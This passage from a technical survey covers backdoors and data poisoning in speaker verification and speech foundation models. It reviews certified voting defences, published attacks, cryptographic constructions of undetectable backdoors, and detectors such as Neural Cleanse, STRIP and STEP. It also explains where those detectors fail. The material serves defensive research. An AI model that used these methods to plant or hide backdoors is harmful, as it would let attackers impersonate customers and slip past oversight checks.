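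*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample to train several models. The method divides the data into kd small buckets and gives each bucket to d of kd models, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data. One poisoned sample now affects d votes, but the attacker can't choose those votes individually. However, the developer has to train d times as many models.

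*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. This raised the share of images with a correct and certified answer by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10. The second round can't help with verification, where it would repeat the first because the only answers are accept and reject.

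Both methods assume that one poisoned sample is enough to change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest an attacker would need to change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, ten parts certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels than 1,000 parts certified with the older calculation.

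For speech, ten parts would be far more practical than 50. If each of the 38 rejecting models in the earlier example needed at least five poisoned samples to change its vote, the attacker would need 70 samples instead of 14. However, the calculation covers only wrong labels, and the exact version applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues bounded how far poison can move the weights during training, but they describe such bounds as very loose after a few training steps.

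Much larger certificates may be impossible. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a method needs at least n clean samples to classify an input correctly, a dataset of N samples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided the models need as little data as possible. Better protection for speaker verification would then have to come mostly from networks that need fewer training speakers.

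### Splitting by recording, video or speaker

The following table divides VoxCeleb2 into 50 parts in three ways, using the dataset's averages of 182 recordings and 24 videos per speaker.

| Unit of the split | What each model trains on | What a certificate of 13 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Nearly all 5,994 speakers, three or four recordings each | 13 recordings |
| Video | About 2,300 speakers, most with a single video | 13 videos, or about 98 recordings |
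| Speaker | About 120 speakers with all their recordings | Everything under 13 speakers' labels, or about 2,400 recordings |

Splitting by recording gives very weak protection, because two average videos contain 15 recordings and could affect 15 models. Splitting by video protects better but may produce poor models, because if a speaker appears in only one video, the network can recognise the microphone or the room instead of the voice.

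Splitting by speaker gives the largest certificate and keeps each person's varied recordings together. But 120 speakers are very few for learning to tell strangers apart. Zhai and colleagues' clean models were inaccurate even with 500, partly because they used older network designs. Voting would recover some accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10, but nobody appears to have measured how much in speaker verification.

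VoxBlink2 would suit this method better. One fiftieth of the dataset still has about 2,200 speakers, and a certificate of 13 would cover 13 malicious accounts. In VoxCeleb2, one uploader can supply clips of many speakers, so the developer would also have to keep each uploader's videos together.

Starting all 50 models from a network trained on unlabelled speech, such as w2v-BERT 2.0, would probably recover most of the lost accuracy. But the guarantee would then depend on that network's training audio being clean, since poison there could affect all 50 votes. The same problem arises if all the models train with the same noise collection or use the same recordings to choose thresholds, unless those come from a trusted source.

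Enrolment must also be trustworthy. All 50 voiceprints come from the same few recordings, so an attacker who replaces half of those recordings can change every vote without altering the training data. The closest work may be *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), which certifies classifiers that learn each class from a few possibly poisoned examples. Enrolment similarly defines a new user from a few recordings, but applying such a certificate to a voiceprint would need a new derivation.

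There appears to be no published certificate against poisoned training data for any open-set biometric, so this use of the vote in speaker verification is inferred from image classification. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, cites a study that certifies speaker recognition, but that study's title refers to additive perturbations, which are changes to the input recording rather than the training data. The vote should transfer easily, because the proof doesn't depend on how a model reaches its answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extended the idea to generated text, which is further from image classification than a yes-or-no decision is.

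### Certificates against the known speaker attacks

The table estimates how many of 50 parts each published attack would reach, compared with training on the same data without the altered recordings.

| Attack | Poison | Parts reached, split by recording | Parts reached, split by labelled speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues, one target | 0.85% of segments, under one label | 50 | 1 |
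| Fortier and colleagues, 20 targets | 16.63% of segments, under 20 labels | 50 | About 17 |
| Zhai and colleagues, 20 triggers | 15% of each group | 50 | Most or all |
| MasterKey | 15% of every speaker's audio | 50 | 50 |

A certificate of 13 covers only the one-target attack, and only if the developer splits the data by speaker. All the altered segments then go to the model that trains on the target's label, and the other 49 models train on data without the trigger. The 20-target attack alters too many parts for the certificate to cover it, but it might still fail. Each of its clicking sounds has one target, so it appears in only one part and would probably change only one vote.

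MasterKey defeats the method because every part contains 15% poison, the same share as the undivided dataset, so all 50 models could learn to accept the same voice. Using more parts wouldn't solve this. To withstand poison under 250 different speakers' labels, a developer would need at least 500 parts, which leaves 12 speakers for each model.

Splitting the training data may help even where the certificate doesn't apply. If an attacker scatters 250 poisoned recordings at random, each of the 50 models gets about five. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, five may be too few to teach any model the trigger. This would be easy to test on speech.

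### A trigger can look like an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that no filter, however good, can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted realistic hats onto training photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged, so each altered image was still a plausible picture of a cat. Adding a hat to other photographs then made the model more likely to classify them as cats.

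A trigger can also exist without an attacker. In ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model label it "tennis ball", because of the images that happen to be in that class. Similarly, a speech network could learn to associate a programme jingle with a presenter whose recordings all contain it, and no analysis of the audio alone would show whether somebody had planned this.

The vote also depends on the assumption that common features are enough for good accuracy. A feature that appears in only a few samples can influence only a few models, so the vote suppresses it whether it is a backdoor or a rare accent.

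Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate how each image affects the output on every other image, then searched for a group of images that strongly reinforce each other. In one test with 1.5% poison, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%. With the spectral filter, accuracy reached only 31.0%.

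The assumption failed in one of eight experiments, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem, but the researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender wouldn't have that information. Training 100,000 speaker networks is also infeasible for most developers.

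The argument is weaker for speech collected from the web than for a folder of anonymous images, because upload dates and account names are evidence about intent that the audio doesn't contain. A developer also may not need to know the intent. A hum that makes different people's voices match is a security flaw even if it comes from a common brand of microphone.

### Backdoors that the trainer hides

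In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result about a different attacker, a company that trains a model for a client. They give two main constructions.

One backdoor construction adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Someone who can only query the model has no efficient way to find an input that activates the backdoor. However, the construction is not designed to hide the check from someone who inspects the network.

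The other construction withstands inspection. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose features have the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the input, and an honest trainer draws the weights g at random and never adjusts them. The malicious trainer picks a secret vector s and draws the weights so that g · s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and the model's answer.

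A malicious trainer can tamper with a model by running the correct algorithm on clean data and manipulating only the random numbers. The training data then contains no poisoned samples for activation clustering or spectral filters to find. Even with access to that data, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from honestly trained ones unless it can also solve lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies.

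This is also why the theorem doesn't directly cover data poisoning. Someone who uploads altered videos controls neither the random numbers nor the weights, and has to rely on ordinary training to create the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conjecture that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral filters have caught it in experiments. Qi and colleagues later built poisoning attacks that largely avoid the separation between poisoned and clean data that those filters need.

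The theorem matters to anyone who downloads a trained speaker network, because even a clean dataset wouldn't rule out a backdoor in its weights. Developers who train the network themselves, with their own random numbers, avoid this particular risk.

A newer construction is closer to speaker verification because it concerns the distance between outputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show how a trainer can plant a secret vector z so that, for every input x, the network gives x and x + z almost the same output even though the two inputs are far apart. Without z, finding such pairs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoored weights have nearly the same distribution as honestly trained ones, so even a detector with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart.

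In a speaker model, an attacker with a recording of the victim could use z to produce a very different signal that still matches the victim's voiceprint, but z wouldn't make the attacker's own voice match a stranger's voiceprint. The proof also requires a first layer that stays random throughout training, whereas developers of speaker networks normally train every layer.

### What theory says about attackers who only alter data

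Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through wrong labels can't achieve the same secrecy. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs contain the trigger, and the attacker uses m labelled examples to teach it to a model. Since ordinary training learned the rule from those examples, a defender with m examples of their own, labelled as triggered or normal, can run the same training and recover the rule about equally well.

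Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. With a cryptographically hard secret, both stayed at chance.

The result is reassuring about wrong-label backdoors, but it concerns recovering the trigger, not finding the poisoned data. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and a bank investigating its first suspicious login has only one. The proof also excludes training inputs that the attacker optimises against the secret rule. Clean-label methods such as gradient matching optimise the training inputs, so the result probably does not cover them.

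### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

If the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, a defender can estimate the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger without running the suspect model on x, so a backdoor at x has no effect. The defender picks two random points on a line through x, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most such inputs, so the defender runs it on both points and extrapolates linearly from its answers to x. Repeating this and taking the median removes occasional bad answers.

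This works without assuming anything about how the attacker built the backdoor, but it depends on the mathematical form of the function that gives the correct answer. The paper has similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The function that determines whether two recordings come from the same person isn't known to be close to any of these. The errors also grow with the number of input values. For the 16,000 numbers that describe two seconds of speech, the basic linear method would need a model 320,000 times as precise as the answer it guarantees.

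*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when defence against backdoors is possible, using a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples also has an efficient defence. For small decision trees, defence is easier than learning. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, a class broad enough to include practical neural networks. A defence for speaker models would therefore have to use a special property of those models or of the attack.

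A simpler defense is to add random noise to a login recording several times and average the results. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that a version of this works against small triggers if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and noise strong enough to drown out an audible click would also obscure the voice. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a given recording, in which case averaging would return the attacker's answer.

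## Testing and repairing a model after training

A bank that downloads a trained speaker network usually doesn't get the training speech, so it can't use activation clustering, influence estimates or training-set filters, which all examine that speech. It can still probe the network's behaviour, check each recording at login, or retrain the network to try to remove any backdoor. The proofs of undetectable backdoors limit what such tests can guarantee, but published attacks on speech models are much cruder than the constructions in those proofs, and some are easy to detect.

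### Rebuilding the smallest trigger for each label

In a classifier with a backdoor, one small change moves almost any input to the attacker's label. Moving every input to some other label takes a much larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, therefore search for the smallest such change for each label. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image x:

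x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y, they look for the m and Δ that

minimise loss(y, x′) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term pushes the model towards label y, and the second keeps the covered area small. They adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

The result is one trigger size per label. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of these sizes from their own median, and it gives each label a score:

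anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label is suspicious if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size is 64 pixels and the denominator is 13, a label with a 16-pixel trigger has an index of 3.7.

All six backdoored image models in the tests had an index above 3, and the clean versions were below 2. In four of the six, the rebuilt trigger appeared in the same place as the real one. In the other two, it looked different and was 6 to 11 times smaller, so the search finds a trigger that activates the backdoor but may not be the one the attacker used.

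The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in one face model. About 29 would be expected by chance, since 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. For the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2, 2.3% would be about 136 false flags, so a developer would need a stricter threshold. Computing time is less of a problem. The face model took 14.6 seconds per label, so 5,994 labels would take about a day. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the time by three quarters by stopping most searches early.

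### Why the search fails on a verifier

Developers discard the vectors W_k after training, so a verification network has no labels to search. A developer who kept the vectors could run the search over the training speakers and might find the one whose label the attacker used. But as Fortier and colleagues stress, the victim isn't among those speakers.

One could replace the label with an enrolled customer's voiceprint v and look for the smallest sound that makes other people's recordings match it:

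minimise −cos(f(x′), v) + λ · |m|

This test covers only customers who have already enrolled, and the bank would have to repeat it for each new customer. It could also flag clean networks as poisoned, since Marras and colleagues made recordings that match many people even when the network has not been poisoned.

The outlier step relies on most labels being clean, but MasterKey puts the same voice under every speaker's name. Every label would then have a similarly small trigger, so none would stand out.

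A search without a target might suit verification better. The developer would look for the smallest sound that makes recordings of different people similar to each other, wherever they end up in the embedding space. This produces a single number for the whole network, so the developer would need several networks known to be clean for comparison. Nobody appears to have tried this search on speaker models.

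Even with a fixed list of speakers, the original search can miss a backdoor. In the *GDBack* experiments, the true target had an anomaly index of 1.71, below the threshold of 2, and several clean speakers scored as high or higher. This is probably because a mask and a pattern can only overlay a fixed sound on the speech, while GDBack's trigger is a filter whose effect depends on the speech.

A developer could search over filters instead. Trying 500 filter settings on 1,000 recordings would take 500,000 runs of the network, less than half the number in one training pass through VoxCeleb2. The settings would have to be closely spaced, because a coarse search could easily miss the trigger. When the experimenters moved the filter's frequency by an eighth at test time, the attack's success rate fell from 98.7% to about 1%. Even a fine search would find only this family of triggers.

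### Comparing two networks

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, designed a test specifically for open-set biometrics and tried it on faces. Each image goes through two networks. Different networks give the same face different coordinates, so a linear translation first converts the second network's embedding e₂ into the coordinates of the first:

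e₂′ = W · e₂ + c

The score is the cosine similarity cos(e₂′, e₁). For an ordinary photograph, the two embeddings are similar and the score is high. If a trigger makes one network output another person's embedding, the other network does not, and the score drops. The researchers fitted W and c on unlabelled faces from a separate collection, so the test needs neither the training data nor a network known to be clean.

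The researchers' backdoors let one particular person pass as another when the image contained a pattern, either a large checkerboard or a small square. They kept the 29 backdoored networks in which the attack worked at least 80% of the time. The table shows the share of attack images that the test missed at thresholds that flagged 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean images. The ranges cover both directions of translation.

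| Pattern | Second network | Missed at 0.1% | Missed at 1% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Clean, same design | 14–43% | 0.6–1.5% | 0% |
| Large | Clean, different design | 76–91% | 37–49% | 2–13% |
| Large | Has a different backdoor | 77% | 31% | 2% |
| Small | Clean, same design | 37–47% | 11–13% | 4% |
| Small | Clean, different design | 77–80% | 32–33% | 5–7% |
| Small | Has a different backdoor | 43% | 12% | 4% |

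The results in the last column overstate how well the method detects backdoors. At that threshold, pairs of clean networks with different designs also flagged 13% to 31% of the images with a pattern, so some of the detections come from the visible pattern and not from the backdoor. At 1%, clean pairs flagged at most 4.2% of these images, which makes that column a fairer measure. At this threshold, a pair with different designs missed a third to a half of the attacks. Pairs with the same design did much better, presumably because a linear translation between them is more accurate.

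Unnervik and colleagues expect the most successful backdoors to be the easiest to detect, because an embedding closer to the victim's is further from the second network's output. That should hold for speech if the attacker and the victim sound different. MasterKey could be an exception because its trigger is a voice near the average. A clean second network would also place that voice near the average, so the two networks' outputs might match.

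The test also fails if both networks have the same backdoor. The researchers consider this hard for an attacker to arrange, since the two networks can come from different suppliers. With speech, it could happen without the attacker arranging it if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned data, so the second network should be trained on different speech, even if it is less accurate.

Verification also allows a simpler use of two networks. The bank enrols each customer in both and accepts a login only if both accept it. This needs no translation, and a backdoor in one network is not enough to open an account. If each network rejects 2% of genuine customers, the pair rejects at most 4%. Requiring both to accept would also stop MasterKey, provided that the clean network separates voices well enough to reject an average one. We would try this method first, although nobody seems to have tested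 it against speaker backdoors.

### Checking whether a login survives mixing and distortion

STRIP, a method from 2019, tests each input as it arrives. It mixes the recording with several clean ones and runs the model on every mixture. An added voice normally makes the model less certain who is speaking, but a strong trigger keeps the answer fixed whatever the defender mixes in. If the model gives speaker i the probability pₙᵢ on mixture n, the average entropy over N mixtures is

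H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

H is close to 0 when the model is certain about every mixture, and STRIP flags recordings whose H is unusually low.

Some triggers don't survive mixing. One attack uses the echo of a particular room and another uses an emotional tone of voice, and a second voice can disturb both. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, add a second check that looks for the opposite symptom. Mild distortions shouldn't change who a clean recording seems to come from, but they can break a delicate trigger, and the model then goes back to the real speaker. STEP works as follows:

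1. Mix the recording with others at three strengths, five times each, and count how often the answer changes.
2. Apply 11 mild distortions, such as noise, room echo, low-pass filtering and changes of speed, and note which of them change the answer.
3. Score how unusual each of the two results is, using detectors trained only on clean recordings.
4. Combine the scores, with more weight on the one that varies less for clean recordings.

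This requires running the network 26 extra times per recording, and the runs can be done in parallel. Unlike STRIP, it needs only the model's answer, not its probabilities.

In the main test, an x-vector network had to identify 251 speakers after training on data that was 20% poisoned. The table gives averages over seven attacks. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered recording gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 50% is chance.

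| Method | What it does to the recording | Average AUROC | Average equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Mixes in speech and applies mild distortions | 97.92% | 4.54% |
| STRIP | Mixes in speech | 90.39% | 13.54% |
| SCALE-UP | Raises the volume | 50.01% | 49.99% |
| NEO | Masks short stretches | 49.56% | 50.44% |
| TeCo | Applies a range of corruptions | 22.82% | 77.10% |

STRIP detected triggers that add a tone or a background sound nearly perfectly, but its AUROC was only about 76% on the echo and the emotional voice. STEP combines mixing and distortions, which complement each other. Mixing alone had a similar weakness to STRIP, reaching 99.8% on an added tone but 58% on the echo, while distortions alone reached 90% on the tone and 94% on the echo.

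Defences designed for images can transfer badly to sound, as the failures of the other methods show. SCALE-UP amplifies recordings to strengthen the trigger, but audio models usually normalise each recording's loudness first, which cancels the amplification. TeCo mostly rated triggered recordings as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its score would give an average of 77%, but it would then fail on the one attack it had detected, an ultrasonic tone.

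STEP also worked on ECAPA-TDNN, with an AUROC of 98.3%. To test it on real playback, the researchers played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones. STEP detected all of the roughly 175 attacks that still succeeded after re-recording.

Wang, Chen and colleagues ran one test on verification itself and got an AUROC of 99.8% and an equal error rate of 1.2%. The test used a d-vector network, the small TIMIT dataset and the cluster attack of Zhai and colleagues, whose triggers are steady tones, the kind that mixing detects best. SCALE-UP, which was no better than chance in the main test, also got above 98% here, because the software used here doesn't normalise loudness. Nearly any method would pass this test, so it is weak evidence about the harder attacks.

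A stable answer also means something different in verification, because the system can only accept or reject. A rejected impostor stays rejected when the defender mixes in another voice, which looks like a trigger that survives mixing, so the check only makes sense for accepted logins. A genuine customer whose score is barely above the threshold T may also be rejected after mild noise is added, which looks like a fragile trigger. Tracking the similarity score instead of the decision would probably help with both problems.

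GDBack's trigger might defeat the distortion check, because loud background noise disrupts normal speech more than the attack. With that noise, the network still identified 98.2% of triggered recordings as the target, while its accuracy on recordings without the trigger fell to 45.8%. The mixing check looks more promising, because the network still identified 88.2% of triggered recordings as the target when another person was talking loudly over them. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it hard to evade both checks, since a trigger that survives distortion also tends to dominate mixtures. They leave testing this to later work.

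An equal error rate of 4.54% means flagging about 45 of every 1,000 honest logins. A bank could accept that if it asked those callers for a second proof of identity, but not if it locked their accounts.

### Cleaning the recording

Another option is to remove the trigger and let the user continue. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024) combines this repair with detection. Its detector is a version of STRIP that mixes in other sound, always with a tenth of the recording's energy, because sound added at a fixed volume would drown a quiet recording and barely affect a loud one. Xin and Lv tested the detector on two networks that recognise ten spoken words. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed at most 1.5% of triggered recordings on one network, but between 2.9% and 16.1% on the other.

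A second network then cleans the flagged recordings. It divides the sound into small cells of time and frequency, keeps the cells in which speech is stronger than the trigger, and silences the rest. This reduced the attack's success rate from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. The models then recognised 86% to 95% of the cleaned words when the trigger had been an environmental sound or a high-pitched tone, but only 61% to 87% when it had been noise spread over many frequencies. Cleaning also damages recordings that contain no trigger, and in the worst case it lowered accuracy on clean speech by 36 percentage points.

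The cleaning network has to learn from flagged recordings paired with clean counterparts, 100 in this case, and a bank facing its first attack won't have them. A bank also has little reason to repair a suspicious login when it can refuse it. The method makes more sense for voice commands in a car.

Xin and Lv's method would probably not remove GDBack's trigger at all. It changes the loudness of each cell in the spectrogram but rebuilds the sound with the original phase (the timing of its waves). In the *GDBack* experiments, the trigger's phase alone activated the backdoor in 99.8% of cases, while its effect on loudness alone did so in 0.3%.

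Applying the same processing to every login takes less computation, but it didn't stop GDBack either. Random phase changes and random filters left the attack's success rate and the accuracy on clean speech almost unchanged. Removing frequencies above those of an ordinary telephone line reduced ECAPA-TDNN's accuracy from 98.9% to 13.6%, but the network still identified 98.9% of triggered recordings as the target. This success rate is hard to interpret because the experimenters don't report how often the network assigned clean speech to the target after the same filtering.

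### Fine-tuning and pruning

The bank can try to repair the network if a test suggests a backdoor, or as a precaution. The obvious method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on trusted speech. In the *GDBack* experiments, 50 passes over 5% of the clean training data barely reduced the attack's success rate. On VoxCeleb1, accuracy on clean speech improved but the backdoor remained. Clean recordings don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make the network unlearn it.

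Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean speech, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs. Light pruning hardly affected the GDBack attack, and pruning heavy enough to suppress it also made the network noticeably worse at identifying speakers. Similarly, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that an earlier pruning method quickly reduced the accuracy of their road-sign model.

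Rebuilding the trigger makes it easier for a defender to target the repair. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' models, 1% of the neurons in one late layer were enough to activate the backdoor, and the rebuilt trigger activated mostly the same neurons as the original. In one face model, the average activation of these neurons was 137 on clean images, 1,004 with the rebuilt trigger and 1,172 with the real one. A defender can prune those neurons, or train the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present. Both methods need a usable rebuilt trigger, which the search didn't find for GDBack.

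### Backdoors inherited from a foundation model

Many developers now download an acoustic foundation model and adapt it to their task instead of training a speech network from scratch. A foundation model of this kind is a large network that has learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio. One example is w2v-BERT 2.0, which some of the most accurate speaker models are built on. If a foundation model contains a backdoor, the developer won't find the poisoned data by examining the company's own recordings, because the backdoor didn't come from them.

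*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) shows that such an attack is practical. The attacker downloads a public model, trains it briefly on about 115 hours of other speech and publishes the altered copy. The attacker doesn't need the original training data or any knowledge of how others will later use the model. The extra training pushes the model's internal representation of any recording with the trigger towards one fixed vector, which contains no information about the speech. It preserves the model's normal behaviour on recordings without the trigger.

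The researchers altered two models, HuBERT and WavLM, and adapted them to nine tasks in the usual way. The table shows the speaker verification results for HuBERT, with a background siren as the trigger.

| Foundation model | Equal error rate without siren | Equal error rate with siren |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Backdoored | 5.5% | 31.3% |

The backdoored model was slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary recordings, so testing its accuracy on them would not raise suspicion. The error rate rose to between 16% and 19% when the trigger was a flute, an oboe or a barking dog.

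This attack disrupts the comparison without targeting a particular speaker. If a customer enrolled with clean recordings, a siren at login should move the embedding away from the voiceprint and lock the customer out. A siren that was also present during enrolment would be more dangerous, because the voiceprint could then lie near the fixed vector and a stranger with the same siren might match it. Yun and colleagues don't report these two cases separately.

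Playing common sounds to a model and watching for errors may not reveal a backdoor. In one experiment on speech recognition, the trigger was a beep followed by a bark. The model got 81.9% of words wrong when the sounds were played in that order, but at most 14.9% when only one was played or the bark came first.

The researchers tested defences only on speech recognition, where the backdoored model had a word error rate of 11.4% on clean speech and 98.4% with the siren. Pruning 60% of the network reduced the error rate with the siren to 37.3% but doubled the rate on clean speech to 23.4%. Deleting part of each input made the results worse. Retraining all layers on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech reduced the error rate with the siren to below 20%, not far above the original model's 14.4%. This took almost 13 times as long as the usual adaptation, which uses ten hours of speech and left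 the backdoor in place. An attacker who doubled the amount of speech used to plant the backdoor regained some of its effect, but not against the longest retraining.

Fine-tuning may have failed against GDBack because it used too little clean speech. On LibriSpeech, 5% of the training data was probably five hours at most, and even ten hours were too little here. VoxCeleb2 contains around 2,400 hours, so a developer who retrains a whole foundation model on it might remove an inherited backdoor without noticing. The backdoor would remain if the developer froze the model and trained only a small network on top. No published work on speaker verification has tested either prediction, and the first assumes that VoxCeleb2 is clean.

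Comparing the downloaded file's hash with one from the model's original publisher takes far less work than retraining, and it would expose this attack immediately, because the attack depends on somebody downloading an altered copy. The comparison doesn't help if the publisher's own version contains the backdoor. In that case, the bank could still get an independent check from a second verifier built on an unrelated foundation model, since a siren that distorts one model's embeddings should barely affect the other's.
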